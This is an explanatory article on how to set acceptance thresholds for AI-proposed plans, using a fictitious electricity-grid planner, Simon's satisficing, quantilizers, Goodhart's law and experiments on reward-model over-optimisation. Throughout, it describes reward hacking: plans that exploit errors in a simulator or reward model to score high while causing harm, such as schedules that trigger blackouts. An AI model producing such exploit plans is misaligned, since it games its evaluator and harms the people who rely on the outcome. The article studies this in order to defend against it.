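# Choosing acceptance thresholds for AI plans: fixed cutoffs, improvement over a baseline, and percentiles

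## What is an acceptance threshold, and what are the three ways to set one?

An acceptance threshold, or "the bar", is the condition that a plan must meet before anyone carries it out. A plan is a course of action or policy that an AI system proposes and its operators accept or reject. A planner can produce far more plans than people have time to examine, so the operators may have a program, the evaluator, score each plan. The acceptance threshold is then a condition on that score.

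There are three main ways to set an acceptance threshold. A fixed cutoff is one number on the score's own scale. A baseline-relative cutoff is the score of a named alternative, such as the status quo, plus a margin. A percentile cutoff accepts a plan only if its score would place it in the top few percent of a set of reference plans.

An electricity grid gives a concrete case. Each week an AI planner proposes a dispatch schedule, which lists the power stations that will run in each hour and how much each will generate. The operators have budgeted 10 million dollars for the week's generation. Their evaluator is a simulator of the grid, which runs each schedule against forecast demand and returns the simulated saving on that budget, so a schedule with a simulated cost of 9.4 million dollars scores 600,000. The schedule that the human dispatchers would otherwise run, the status quo, scores 200,000.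 (The grid is fictitious and its figures are deliberately round.)

### Maximising and satisficing

The textbook way to use such scores is to maximise, which means scoring every possible schedule and taking the highest. To do this, a chooser must attach a definite payoff to every possible outcome and put all the payoffs in one consistent order. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (*Quarterly Journal of Economics*, 1955), the political scientist and economist Herbert Simon saw "a complete lack of evidence" that people perform these computations in choices of any complexity. He proposed a cruder payoff with only two values, satisfactory and unsatisfactory. Psychologists call the boundary between them the aspiration level.

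The word "satisficing" appeared in a companion paper, "Rational Choice and the Structure of the Environment" (*Psychological Review*, 1956). In his 1978 Nobel lecture, Simon described how decision-makers form an aspiration for how good an alternative they should find, and stop searching when they find one that meets it. An agent that chooses this way is a satisficer.

Simon's own example was the sale of a house, in which the seller regards 15,000 dollars or more as acceptable and anything less as unsatisfactory. Simon himself raised the obvious objection that any sensible seller would rather have 25,000 dollars than 16,000, even though both are acceptable. One of his replies was that offers may arrive one at a time, and the seller may have to take or refuse each before seeing the next, so the seller never chooses between 16,000 and 25,000. Another was that extra money may matter little above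 a certain point, in which case a two-valued payoff, acceptable or unsatisfactory, is a fair approximation to the seller's real preferences.

Accepting a plan that meets a threshold can also take much less computation than searching for the best one. Simon estimated that sixteen moves in the middle of a chess game, eight by each player, allow about $10^{24}$ legal variations. In the two positions he tried, searching for a clearly won position instead of the best move required examining fewer than 100 lines.

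His comparison with linear programming applies almost unchanged to dispatch. A feasible schedule satisfies a list of inequalities: no station exceeds its capacity, no line exceeds its limit, and generation covers demand in every hour. An optimal schedule is the cheapest feasible one. If the operators require only that the saving exceed some amount, they add one more inequality to the list and can stop searching as soon as a schedule satisfies them all.

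Tamatsukuri and Takahashi (2018), in *Guaranteed satisficing and finite regret*, note that if the threshold lies between the values of the best and second-best actions, only the best action is satisfactory, so a satisficer that finds it has maximised. Setting the threshold there requires some knowledge of the values in advance.

Simon's aspiration level rises when the chooser easily finds satisfactory alternatives and falls when they are scarce, although a persistent chooser may keep the level fixed and widen the search instead. Some AI safety research uses the word "aspiration" differently. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (2024) allows an aspiration to be an interval for the agent's expected total, so that expected total can be too high as well as too low. The agent mixes its chosen action with a counteracting one to stay within the interval.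 The dispatch planner's thresholds are only minimums, so a schedule can't fail by scoring too high.

### First-acceptable-plan search

Applied to the dispatch planner, satisficing is a short procedure:

1. The operators fix the bar before the search starts, say at 500,000 dollars.
2. The planner draws one schedule.
3. The simulator scores it.
4. If the score meets the bar, the search stops and the operators adopt that schedule, even if the next draw would have been better.
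5. If the score falls short, the planner discards the schedule and goes back to step 2. After 100 failures the search ends and the dispatchers run the status quo.

The limit in step 5 is there because, as Simon pointed out, nothing guarantees that a satisfactory alternative exists.

How long the search takes depends on the pass rate, the share of proposed plans that meet the threshold. If the draws are independent and the pass rate is $r$, a search without a limit takes $1/r$ draws on average. At a pass rate of 4 percent, that average is 25 schedules, and the chance that all 100 fail is $0.96^{100}$, or about 1.7 percent.

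Chance determines which acceptable schedule the operators get. Simon observed that a chess player who takes the first winning move is hard to predict, because we have no theory of the order in which players examine moves. The planner proposes schedules in random order, so the one it accepts is a random draw from its proposals that meet the threshold. If it proposes one acceptable schedule ten times as often as another, it is ten times as likely to return it, regardless of their scores. A best-of-$n$ planner instead draws $n$ schedules and keeps the one with the highest score.

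### Proxy score and true value

So far we have used the simulated saving to stand for a good week on the grid, but a plan can have a high simulated saving and still lead to a bad week. The proxy score of a plan is the number the evaluator gives it. Its true value is how good the plan would be by the standard the operators care about, which for a grid includes the real fuel bill, wear on the turbines and whether the lights stay on. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs*, an essay on the mathematics of choosing without maximising, uses $U$ for the proxy and $U^*$ for the true utility function, so $U(p)$ is the proxy score of plan $p$ and $U^*(p)$ is its true value. The operators would like to set a condition on $U^*(p)$, but before the week begins they can compute only $U(p)$.

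An action can therefore look satisfactory without being so, and Tamatsukuri and Takahashi call such an action "spuriously satisfactory". They study a choice among several actions, each of which pays out with a fixed but unknown probability, like a row of slot machines. Suppose the aspiration level is a payout rate of 0.5. A machine whose true rate is 0.4 may happen to pay on three of its first four plays, giving it an observed rate of 0.75, which is above the aspiration level. This kind of error shrinks with repetition because, by the law of large numbers, observed averages approach the true rates. Tamatsukuri and Takahashi use this law to prove that the algorithm eventually settles on truly satisfactory actions.

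A simulator's errors don't necessarily shrink with more runs. If its programmers left out the cost of restarting a coal unit, a schedule that stops and starts the unit every night will get the same inflated score on every run. An exploit plan is one that gets a high proxy score from such an error but has a very low true value.

### Where the plans come from

A percentile is measured against a population, and two populations are easy to confuse here. The proposal distribution is the one the planner draws its candidates from. The reference distribution is one that the operators trust to have low average harm. For the grid, the reference distribution might be the 1,000 weekly schedules that human dispatchers wrote over the past twenty years or so. *New paper* (2015), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), suggests using a similar source, a set of actions weighted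 by how likely a human is to perform them.

A model trained to imitate the grid's dispatchers has a different distribution from the dispatchers' record, so trusting the record does not automatically justify trusting the model. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) describes this problem for AI systems that optimise a reward while a penalty keeps them close to a trusted policy, when the designers have only a learned approximation of that policy. The approximation leaves some probability on strange behaviour that it cannot confidently rule out, and optimising for reward can produce exactly that behaviour. The paper recommends a "pessimistic" imitator, which follows the principle "Don't do anything I might never do", but such an imitator may give so little probability to everything that no policy stays close to it.

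### The three bars in symbols

A fixed cutoff accepts plan $p$ if

$$U(p) \ge c.$$

If $c$ is 500,000 dollars, a schedule must have a simulated saving of at least that much to be accepted, regardless of how other schedules score. An exam with a pass mark of 50 out of 100 works the same way, as does the house seller's threshold of 15,000 dollars.

A baseline-relative cutoff compares the plan with a named alternative $p_0$, here the status quo, and asks for a margin $m$:

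$$U(p) \ge U(p_0) + m.$$

The status quo scores 200,000 dollars, so a margin of 250,000 sets the threshold at 450,000. Similarly, an employee might change jobs only for at least 5,000 dollars a year more than their current salary. In his example of selling a house, Simon remarked that economic theory would set the seller's lowest acceptable price at the point where selling and not selling are equally attractive, which is a baseline-relative cutoff with a margin of zero.

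A percentile cutoff takes a little more work. Let $P$ be the reference distribution and $q$ the fraction to admit. Adapted to plans and scores, the definition in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) is

$$M_q = \inf\{\, M : \Pr_{x \sim P}(U(x) > M) \le q \,\},$$

and a plan passes if $U(p) > M_q$. In words, $M_q$ is the lowest score that no more than a fraction $q$ of the reference plans exceed. To find it for the grid with $q$ at 5 percent, the operators run all 1,000 past schedules through the simulator and sort them by score. Fifty schedules may lie above the line, so $M_q$ is the score of the fifty-first, say 520,000 dollars. Ties make the rule slightly stricter: if the fortieth to the sixtieth schedules all score exactly 520,000, only 39 lie above it, and the bar admits 3.9 percent of the record. A scholarship for applicants whose marks would have put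 them in the top 5 percent of last year's class follows the same rule.

The fraction $q$ describes the reference distribution, so it doesn't directly determine how often the planner's proposals pass. A planner with a different proposal distribution might have a pass rate of 1 percent or 40 percent against the same bar. The pass rate equals $q$ (ties aside) only if the planner draws from the reference distribution itself. The first acceptable plan is then a random member of the top fraction $q$ of that distribution, which makes the planner a quantilizer.

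With these settings, a schedule that scores 480,000 dollars passes the baseline-relative threshold and fails the other two. One that scores 510,000 dollars fails only the percentile threshold. Once the week's data are in, each rule gives a threshold in dollars, but the operators need different information to calculate it. The fixed cutoff requires only $c$, the baseline-relative rule requires the score of one other schedule, and the percentile rule requires the scores of a thousand schedules.

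### A bar for usefulness and a ceiling on harm

All of these are performance bars, which demand a minimum of usefulness. A safety ceiling is a limit on the chance of harm:

$$\Pr(\text{harm} \mid p) \le \varepsilon.$$

For the grid, harm might mean a blackout, and $\varepsilon$ might be one in a thousand per week. A schedule that saves 700,000 dollars by keeping almost no spare capacity meets the 500,000-dollar threshold, but its blackout risk of one in a hundred exceeds $\varepsilon$. A very cautious schedule with a risk of one in ten thousand is safe enough but saves only 300,000 dollars. Operators who require both conditions must reject both schedules.

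The idea of limiting the chance of a bad result is nearly as old as satisficing. Simon's 1953 draft of *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, written for the RAND Corporation, lists several conditions that use a payoff level $k$. One requires every possible outcome to have a payoff of at least $k$, another requires the expected payoff to reach $k$, and a third appears to limit the total probability of outcomes below $k$. A plan can meet one of these conditions and fail the others. Suppose $k$ is 500,000 dollars, and a schedule saves 800,000 dollars in 99 weeks out of 100 and loses 5 million in the other. Its expected saving is 742,000 dollars, which is above $k$, but it fails the condition on every outcome, and it fails any limit below 1 percent on the probability of a bad week.

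The operators also don't have to let a large saving make up for a risk. *Simon's bounded rationality* (Giarlotta and Petralia, 2024) describes a model in which the chooser sets a separate minimum for each criterion and accepts only options that meet them all. If the operators set separate minimums for savings and reliability, no amount of money saved can make up for a shortfall in reliability, as it could if they added the two into a single score.

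A safety ceiling requires an estimate of the chance of harm, which some researchers try to replace with a proof. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) defines a world model as a mathematical description of how an AI system affects the world outside it. For the grid, the model would cover how power flows and equipment failures respond to a schedule. A safety specification is a formal statement of which effects are acceptable, for instance that no hospital loses power. A verifier checks the system against the specification and supplies either a proof that it complies or an upper bound on the probability that it does not. Either result holds only relative to the world model.

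## Why does a low bar admit poor plans while a high bar selects for errors in the score?

How likely first-acceptable-plan search is to return a particular plan depends on how often the planner proposes that plan and on the pass rate $r$. Let $\pi(p)$ be the chance that a single draw is plan $p$. The search ends on draw $k$ with plan $p$ if the first $k-1$ draws all fail and the next one is $p$. If the draws are independent and $p$ passes, the probability of this is $(1-r)^{k-1}\pi(p)$, and summing over every $k$ gives

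$$\Pr(\text{accept } p) = \pi(p)\left(1 + (1-r) + (1-r)^2 + \dots\right) = \frac{\pi(p)}{r}.$$

A limit on the number of draws makes the search fail more often, but it doesn't change the mix of plans that a successful search returns.

Every bar therefore implies a pass rate, and the pass rate determines most of what follows. Plans below the bar drop out, and every other plan becomes $1/r$ times as likely as it was in a single draw. At a pass rate of 5 percent that factor is 20, for good plans and harmful ones alike. If exploit plans make up a share $e$ of the proposals and always pass, they make up a share $e/r$ of the accepted plans. (The bound on expected harm that comes with a percentile cutoff rests on the same factor.)

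The argument assumes that plans are drawn independently from one distribution. A planner that uses each rejection to move its next proposal closer to the bar violates this assumption, and it may reach the exploit plans much sooner than the formula predicts.

### The dispatch example with exploit plans

In this example, the status quo scores zero and one point is worth 20,000 dollars. Of the planner's proposals, 99.9 percent are ordinary schedules. The simulator scores these exactly right, and their values follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 10. The other 0.1 percent are exploit plans, which take advantage of the simulator's error about restarting coal units. Each one scores 60, but in reality the units fail to restart and the city loses power, so its true value is −1,000, a loss of 20 million dollars.

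| Cutoff | Proposals that pass | Exploits among accepted plans | Average score of accepted plans | Expected true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.2% | 8.1 | 6.0 |
| 9 | 18.5% | 0.5% | 14.7 | 9.0 |
| 12.8 | 10.1% | 1.0% | 18.0 | 7.5 |
| 23.3 | 1.1% | 9% | 29.7 | −67 |
| 30.9 | 0.2% | 50% | 46.8 | −483 |

The last three cutoffs, rounded to one decimal place, pass 10, 1 and 0.1 percent of ordinary schedules. At the cutoff of 23.3, the ordinary schedules that pass are 0.999 percent of all proposals and the exploits are 0.1 percent, so exploits are 0.1/1.099, or about 9 percent, of the proposals that pass. The ordinary schedules above that cutoff are worth 26.7 points on average, so the expected true value of a passing proposal is $0.909 \times 26.7 - 0.091 \times 1000$, or about −67.

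With no bar, the expected true value is −1, because half the ordinary schedules are worse than the status quo and the exploits pull the average below zero. A cutoff of 0 removes that half, but 38 percent of the ordinary schedules it accepts are mediocre, beating the status quo by less than 5 points.

The average score in the table rises with each higher bar, so operators who watched only the scores would think each one was an improvement. Checking 100 random proposals by hand might not help either, because there would be a 90 percent chance that none was an exploit, and the simulator would then look perfect.

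The limit of 100 draws reduces the damage. At a cutoff of 30.9, the search fails about 82 percent of the time and the dispatchers run the status quo, so the expected result for the week is about −88 instead of −483. At a cutoff of 9, the search almost never fails, so the limit makes no difference.

For one week, with the proposals and the simulator unchanged, operators could express any row of the table as any of the three kinds of cutoff. The second row is a fixed cutoff of 9, a margin of 9 over the status quo, or the top 18.5 percent of the planner's own proposals. The three cutoffs give different results only when something changes. A fixed cutoff keeps the required score constant and lets the pass rate change. A baseline-relative cutoff keeps the margin constant, so the required score moves with the status quo. A percentile cutoff keeps the admitted fraction of the reference distribution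 constant, so the required score moves with that distribution.

### Why the best bar lies in the middle

If the operators raise the bar slightly from $c$, the only schedules that drop out are ordinary ones worth about $c$. Losing them raises the average true value of the accepted schedules if $c$ is below that average and lowers it if $c$ is above. The best cutoff therefore equals the expected true value of the schedules it accepts, which is why both are 9 in the second row of the table.

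The same condition shows how the best bar moves. If exploits are a share $e$ of proposals and each one does harm $H$, it rearranges to

$$(1-e)\,\mathbb{E}[\max(V-c,\,0)] = e\,(H+c),$$

where $V$ is the true value of an ordinary schedule. The left side is the average amount by which ordinary schedules exceed the bar (counting those below it as zero), and it shrinks as the bar rises. The right side is the price of the exploits. If exploits are ten times rarer, the best cutoff rises from 9 to about 19. If they are as common as before but only a tenth as harmful, it rises to almost the same place, 18.7.

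If exploits are instead ten times as common, the best cutoff and the expected true value are both −9, so the operators would do better to run the status quo every week. The planner breaks even when $e$ times $H$ is about 4 points, for instance when one proposal in 250 is an exploit with a true value of −1,000. Above that, no sensible cutoff makes this planner worth using.

(A cutoff just above 60 would technically exclude every exploit, since they all score exactly 60. Only about one proposal in a billion would pass it, and real exploits wouldn't all have the same score.)

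Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) present a more general result in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*. For a family of selection methods that includes best-of-$n$, they conclude that as selection gets stronger, the expected true reward either moves in one direction throughout or turns exactly once. Where it rises and then falls, they call the turning point the hacking threshold. Their theorem covers any bounded, non-negative true reward, which seems too broad to hold for every proxy, because if true reward alternates between good and bad several times as the score rises, the average can turn more than once. A single peak is a safe expectation when the true reward itself rises and then falls as the score increases.

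### Regressional and extremal Goodhart

The general name for this problem is Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave it its best-known wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, divide it into four forms. They start with a regulator that can't observe its goal, so it sets an acceptance threshold $c$ and permits only the states whose metric is at least $c$. This selection alone can produce two of the forms, regressional and extremal. The causal form arises when the regulator's intervention breaks the link between metric and goal, and the adversarial form arises when another agent games the metric.

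Regressional Goodhart occurs when ordinary noise in the score makes high scores partly a result of luck. Suppose the simulator's score for an ordinary schedule is the true value plus an independent normal error with a standard deviation of 5. By Bayes' rule, the expected true value is 0.8 times the score, so a schedule that scores 20 is worth 16 on average and one that scores 40 is worth 32. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this effect unavoidable for any inexact metric. It is fairly harmless for choosing a bar, because a higher cutoff still raises the average true value of the accepted schedules. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls it the easiest form of Goodhart to beat, since an operator who knows the size of the noise can correct for it.

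Extremal Goodhart is a more serious problem. The plans with the highest scores may be unlike the plans on which anyone checked the score, so the relationship between score and quality may not hold for them. Manheim and Garrabrant describe two ways this happens. In one, the metric is a simplification that works well in the familiar range, like a straight line fitted to a curve that bends only further out. In the other, the relationship changes past some point, as when wind too strong for an anemometer makes it read too low.

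The coal units fit the first description. A simulator that mishandles restarts does no harm while dispatchers restart a unit twice a year, but it badly misjudges a schedule that restarts the unit every night. *Embedded Agency* compares the difference between the two forms to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation. It notes that the extremal form is harder to anticipate because behaviour changes sharply as optimisation increases.

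A high bar can select for errors in the score even when the score correlates strongly with true value. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a small example in which a generator produces three outputs, with probabilities of 49, 49 and 2 percent. Their true acceptabilities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, but their rewards are 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64 because the reward includes a spurious component that strongly favours the third output. Across the generator's normal output, reward and acceptability still have a correlation of about 0.88. A bar of 0.4 admits everything, for an average acceptability of 0.74. A bar of 0.5 removes the second output and raises the average to 0.88. A bar of 0.63 leaves only the third output, and the average falls to 0.4.

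### Light-tailed and heavy-tailed error

Normally distributed noise leaves the ranking intact, but some other kinds of noise don't. The score is $U = V + X$, where $V$ is the true value and $X$ is the error. A very high score requires a large $V$, a large $X$ or some of each, and most accepted plans will have reached their scores in whichever of these ways is most likely.

In a normal distribution, large values quickly become improbable. Of the draws at least 4 standard deviations above the mean, fewer than 1 percent are at least 5 above it. If both $V$ and $X$ behave like this, a high score most likely comes from a moderately large amount of each, so schedules that clear a higher bar tend to have more true value. In a heavy-tailed distribution, the chance of exceeding $x$ falls more slowly than any exponential. Suppose one schedule in 1,000 has an error above 30 points, and the chance falls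 only eightfold each time the size doubles. Then one in 8,000 has an error above 60. Only one ordinary schedule in a billion has a true value above 60, so practically every schedule that clears a bar of 60 does so because of error, and its true value is not much different from that of a schedule picked at random.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved theorems that formalise this intuition. They mainly study language model training, but they also analyse selection by a threshold, $U \ge t$, and remark that it could model a satisficer that takes random acceptable actions. Two of their results apply directly to first-acceptable-plan search. Both assume that $V$ and $X$ are independent and that $V$ has a finite mean.

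In the light-tailed case, the ratio $\Pr(X > t+1)/\Pr(X > t)$ goes to zero as $t$ grows, as it does for normal error. If $V$ has no upper limit, then

$$\lim_{t\to\infty} \mathbb{E}[V \mid X+V \ge t] = \infty,$$

so a high enough bar delivers as much true value as anyone could want. In the heavy-tailed case, $X$ is subexponential, which is slightly stronger than heavy-tailed and means that when the sum of two independent errors is very large, one of them is usually responsible for nearly all of it. The tail of $V$ must also be lighter than that of $X$ by more than a linear factor. Then

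$$\lim_{t\to\infty} \mathbb{E}[V \mid X+V \ge t] = \mathbb{E}[V].$$

Kwa and colleagues call this "catastrophic Goodhart", although the outcome is only as bad as not selecting at all. The operators would search through thousands of schedules and get one no better, on average, than the first one drawn.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, examine how the expected true value of the selected options changes as the bar rises, not only its limit. In their model, true value is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and they keep the top fraction $\alpha$ of options by score, so a smaller $\alpha$ means a higher bar. As $\alpha$ shrinks, the expected true value rises to a plateau if the error in the score is exponential, which is the boundary between light and heavy tails. If the error follows a power law, the expected true value rises, then falls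 sharply and returns to the average over all options.

Where raising the bar lowers the average true value of accepted plans, score and true value are negatively correlated among the top scorers. For large power-law errors, the more error a plan needs to clear the bar, the further past the bar it lands on average. A plan with a low true value needs a bigger error to pass, so it tends to score higher than a better plan that also passes.

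El-Mhamdi and Hoang derive from this a rough rule for how selective it is safe to be. If the correlation between score and true value is $\rho$, they suggest keeping at least a fraction $\sqrt{\rho^{-2}-1}$ of the options. That is nearly half at a correlation of 0.9 and 14 percent at 0.99. Keeping only the top 1 percent would require a correlation of 0.99995. The rule is too strict in some cases. When the error is normally distributed, the harm never occurs, and when true value has a power-law tail of its own, their calculations show the reversal starting only at about the top one in four million.

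Most of these results describe what happens in the limit, but a real search can test only a limited number of candidates. *Whether or Where?* (2026) tested best-of-$n$ on synthetic data with up to 512 candidates. Normal error never produced a downturn in true value. The heavy-tailed tests used Student's $t$ distribution, whose tails get lighter as its degrees of freedom increase. With 2.5 to 6 degrees of freedom, true value began to fall before 512 candidates at every correlation tested. With 30, it was still rising at 512, although the theory puts this case in the same class and places the downturn at a larger number of candidates. Operators who test a range of bars and see only improvement may have light-tailed errors, or they may not have set the bar high enough to see the downturn.

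### When the error depends on the plan

If error and true value are independent, plans selected for a high score can't be worse on average than plans drawn at random. The average true value in the dispatch table still falls to −483 because its errors aren't independent of true value. Every exploit has both an error of 1,060 points and a true value of −1,000. Kwa and colleagues think the independence assumption fails in practice too.

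A high bar can still admit mediocre plans when errors are light-tailed and average zero, if those errors depend on the plans' true value. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which true value has a standard deviation of 1, and the evaluator makes normal errors, with a standard deviation of 2, only on plans whose true value lies between −1 and 1. It scores all other plans perfectly. As the bar rises, nearly all the plans that pass come from that mediocre band, because only their scores can be inflated. The expected true value of accepted plans can't end up above 1, however high the bar goes.

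El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a much worse case, in which the error has the same mean and variance for plans of every quality, but its tail gets heavier as true value gets lower. As selection gets stricter, it eventually favours the worst plans, and the expected true value of the selected plans goes to minus infinity. A simulator's errors might follow this pattern if reckless schedules are the hardest to simulate.

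Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, return to the question without assuming independence. When true value and error are jointly normal and true value has the larger variance, they find that expected true value still grows in proportion to the bar:

$$\mathbb{E}[V \mid U > t] \sim \frac{\mathrm{Var}(V) + \mathrm{Cov}(V,X)}{\mathrm{Var}(V) + \mathrm{Var}(X) + 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(V,X)}\; t.$$

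The condition on the variances matters. If $V$ has a standard deviation of 10, $X$ has one of 20 and their covariance is −150, the fraction is −0.25, and raising the bar by one point lowers expected true value by a quarter of a point. Higher scores would then go with lower true value at every level, though, so operators would have a fair chance of noticing.

The failure in their heavy-tailed example is harder to notice in advance. True value is positive and exponentially distributed, and large errors occur with low true values, so the expected true value falls toward zero, the minimum possible, as the bar rises. Surprisingly, it falls faster when the error's tail is lighter. Doubling a high bar cuts the expected true value to a quarter if the tail shrinks like $1/x^2$, and to an eighth if it shrinks like $1/x^3$. So to predict how quickly a high bar will hurt them, the operators need to know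 how the errors relate to true value as well as how heavy the tail is.

Two groups of plans with purely normal scores can produce a reversal as well. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) considers correct answers with mean score $\mu_c$ and standard deviation $\sigma_c$, and wrong ones with $\mu_w$ and $\sigma_w$. If correct answers score higher on average but wrong answers vary more, best-of-$n$ first improves and then deteriorates. The top wrong answer catches up with the top correct one at roughly

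$$n^\star = \exp\left(\frac{(\mu_c-\mu_w)^2}{2(\sigma_w-\sigma_c)^2}\right).$$

Suppose the planner's good schedules have a mean score of 10 and a standard deviation of 10, while its bad ones have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 15. At an acceptance cutoff of 10, a good schedule passes about twice as often as a bad one. At 30 they pass equally often, and at 40 a good schedule passes about a third as often. If the standard deviation for bad schedules is 12 instead of 15, the crossing point moves from 30 to 60, where fewer than one schedule in a million of either kind would pass. $n^\star$ rises from about 7 to about 270,000, so this 3-point difference determines whether the operators would ever encounter the problem.

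## What have experiments with language models shown about raising the bar?

Language models are convenient for testing the effects of stricter selection, because a model can write thousands of answers to one question and a program can score them all. The program is usually a reward model, which is trained on examples to predict which answers people prefer, and its output serves as the proxy score. Most of these experiments use best-of-$n$, which keeps the highest-scoring of $n$ answers, instead of an acceptance threshold. Raising $n$ makes selection stricter.

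### Best-of-n as a stand-in for a bar

We can compare best-of-$n$ with a bar by replacing each answer's score with its rank $u$, the share of the model's answers that score lower. If there are no ties, the ranks of random answers are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The best of $n$ answers has a rank below $u$ only if all $n$ do, which has probability $u^n$. Its rank therefore has density $nu^{n-1}$ and average $n/(n+1)$, which is 0.909 for $n = 10$ and 0.990 for $n = 100$.

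Researchers usually measure the strength of selection by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the base model, meaning the model before any selection. For each selected answer, take the logarithm of the factor by which selection made it more likely, then average over the selected answers. Under best-of-$n$ the factor at rank $u$ is $nu^{n-1}$, and the average of $\log u$ is $-1/n$, so the divergence is

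$$\log n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

With natural logarithms, this is 1.40 for $n = 10$ and 3.62 for $n = 100$.

A bar with pass rate $r$ makes every accepted plan $1/r$ times as likely, so its divergence is $\log(1/r)$ and the average rank of an accepted plan is $1 - r/2$. Best-of-10 gives the same average rank as a bar that 18 percent of proposals pass, and best-of-100 gives the same average rank as a bar that 2 percent pass. Raising $n$ therefore approximates raising the bar fairly well.

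Best-of-$n$ imitates a bar imperfectly because it favours the highest-scoring plans, while a bar treats all passing plans alike. In the dispatch example, exploit plans outscore almost every ordinary schedule, so best-of-10 returns one whenever it draws one, which happens about 1 percent of the time. The cutoff of 9 has almost the same average rank but returns an exploit plan only 0.5 percent of the time. The expected true value is 5.3 points under best-of-10 and 9.0 under the cutoff. Best-of-$n$ reaches its highest expected true value, 6.6 points, at $n = 6$, and falls to −73 by $n = 100$. When the worst errors have the highest scores, a best-of-$n$ experiment therefore somewhat overstates the danger of a bar with the same average rank.

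### The gold score rises and then falls

Detecting over-optimisation requires the true value of each answer as well as its proxy score, and human judgements are expensive. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, therefore used a fixed "gold-standard" reward model in place of human judges. They trained a proxy reward model on the gold model's labels, selected answers by proxy score, and then checked the gold scores of those answers. As selection strengthened, the gold score rose to a peak and then fell, while the proxy score kept improving.

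They repeated the test with reinforcement learning, in which training gradually shifts the model towards high-scoring answers. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, a follow-up from 2024, gives the fitted curve as

$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d),$$

where $R$ is the gold score, $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the size of the proxy model and its training data. The curve peaks where $\log d = \alpha/\beta - 1$. If $\alpha$ is twice $\beta$, for example, the peak comes at a divergence of about 7.4.

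Gao and colleagues also compared language models of different sizes in their 2022 preprint. Larger models gave better answers and gained less from selection than smaller ones, but their gold scores peaked at about the same divergence. If that carried over to dispatch, the operators would have to improve the simulator to make a high bar safe, because buying a bigger planner wouldn't do it.

A limit on KL divergence transfers poorly from one search method to another, though. The forum post *scaling laws for reward model overoptimization*, which is about the same work, notes that reinforcement learning uses much more KL divergence than best-of-$n$ for the same amount of optimisation. The relationship between proxy score and gold score was similar for the two methods, so a limit on the proxy score might transfer better.

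Over-optimisation also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) tested methods that train a language model directly on people's preferences. The same curve fitted the results with half the error of a quadratic when GPT-4's verdicts replaced the gold score. These methods tend to exploit answer length, but correcting for it did not reduce the over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

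### Locating the hacking threshold

Khalaf and colleagues consider any setting $\theta$, such as $n$ in best-of-$n$, for which an increase always raises both the average proxy reward and the KL divergence. They say hacking occurs if some value $\theta^\dagger$ gives a higher average true reward than every setting above it. They call the largest such value the hacking threshold, which is the turning point in true reward.

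Their simplest example has a proxy score equal to the rank $u$ and a true reward proportional to $u^{12}(1-u)$, scaled to a maximum of 1. The true reward rises until about the 92nd percentile, then falls to zero at the top. A single random answer averages 0.19. Best-of-$n$ sampling peaks at 0.68, with $n = 12$ and $n = 13$ tied, and falls to 0.27 at $n = 100$. Setting a bar at roughly the 86th or 87th percentile and accepting everything above it does better, with an average of 0.80.

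Their algorithm for finding the threshold, HedgeTune, relies on their result that the true reward turns at most once. At the peak, a small increase in $n$ changes nothing, so

$$\int_0^1 r_t(u)\,(1 + n\ln u)\,u^{n-1}\,du = 0,$$

where $r_t(u)$ is the true reward at rank $u$. The factor $1 + n\ln u$ is negative below rank $e^{-1/n}$ and positive above it, because raising $n$ moves probability from the lower ranks to the higher ones. At $n = 12$ the dividing line is the 92nd percentile. HedgeTune works as follows:

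1. Collect a sample of answers with both a proxy score and a true score.
2. Convert the proxy scores to percentile ranks.
3. Solve the equation numerically for $n$ and round to the nearest whole number.

Khalaf and colleagues first tested this on a deliberately flawed evaluator. A 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia language model wrote 60,000 summaries of one Reddit post. The researchers reversed the proxy for the top-scoring summaries, so that better summaries got lower scores, and left the rest accurate. As expected, the true reward rose and then fell as $n$ grew. They also tried a softer rule, which draws $n$ answers and picks one at random, favoring those with higher scores. When the proxy was wrong about only the top 5 percent of summaries, a well-tuned version of this rule earned about 10 percent more true reward than ordinary best-of-$n$ from around $n = 50$ onwards.

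The second test used errors that arose naturally in training. The data set had 1,000 prompts with 12,600 answers each, and AlpacaRM, a reward model trained on human preferences, supplied the gold scores. Khalaf and colleagues trained small proxy models of 44 million parameters on 10,000, 20,000, 46,000 or 80,000 comparisons, with either no label noise or 25 percent, and with four random seeds each. They used each proxy to select answers to 800 prompts.

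The shape of the curve varied from proxy to proxy. Hacking was more pronounced with noisy labels and with less training data. For some proxies, the true reward fell as soon as $n$ exceeded 1, so the best policy was no selection. For others, it fell or stayed flat at low and moderate $n$ and then rose suddenly, which Khalaf and colleagues call "reward grokking" and do not explain. So an operator who sees no benefit from a few moderate bars might still gain from a higher one, depending on small differences in the evaluator.

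When a proxy did have a peak, a well-chosen $n$ reached it. Beyond the peak, the soft rule stayed almost level instead of collapsing. HedgeTune needs true scores to find the peak, at least for a one-time calibration. Khalaf and colleagues suggest that a stronger but more expensive evaluator could supply them.

### Win rate and expected reward

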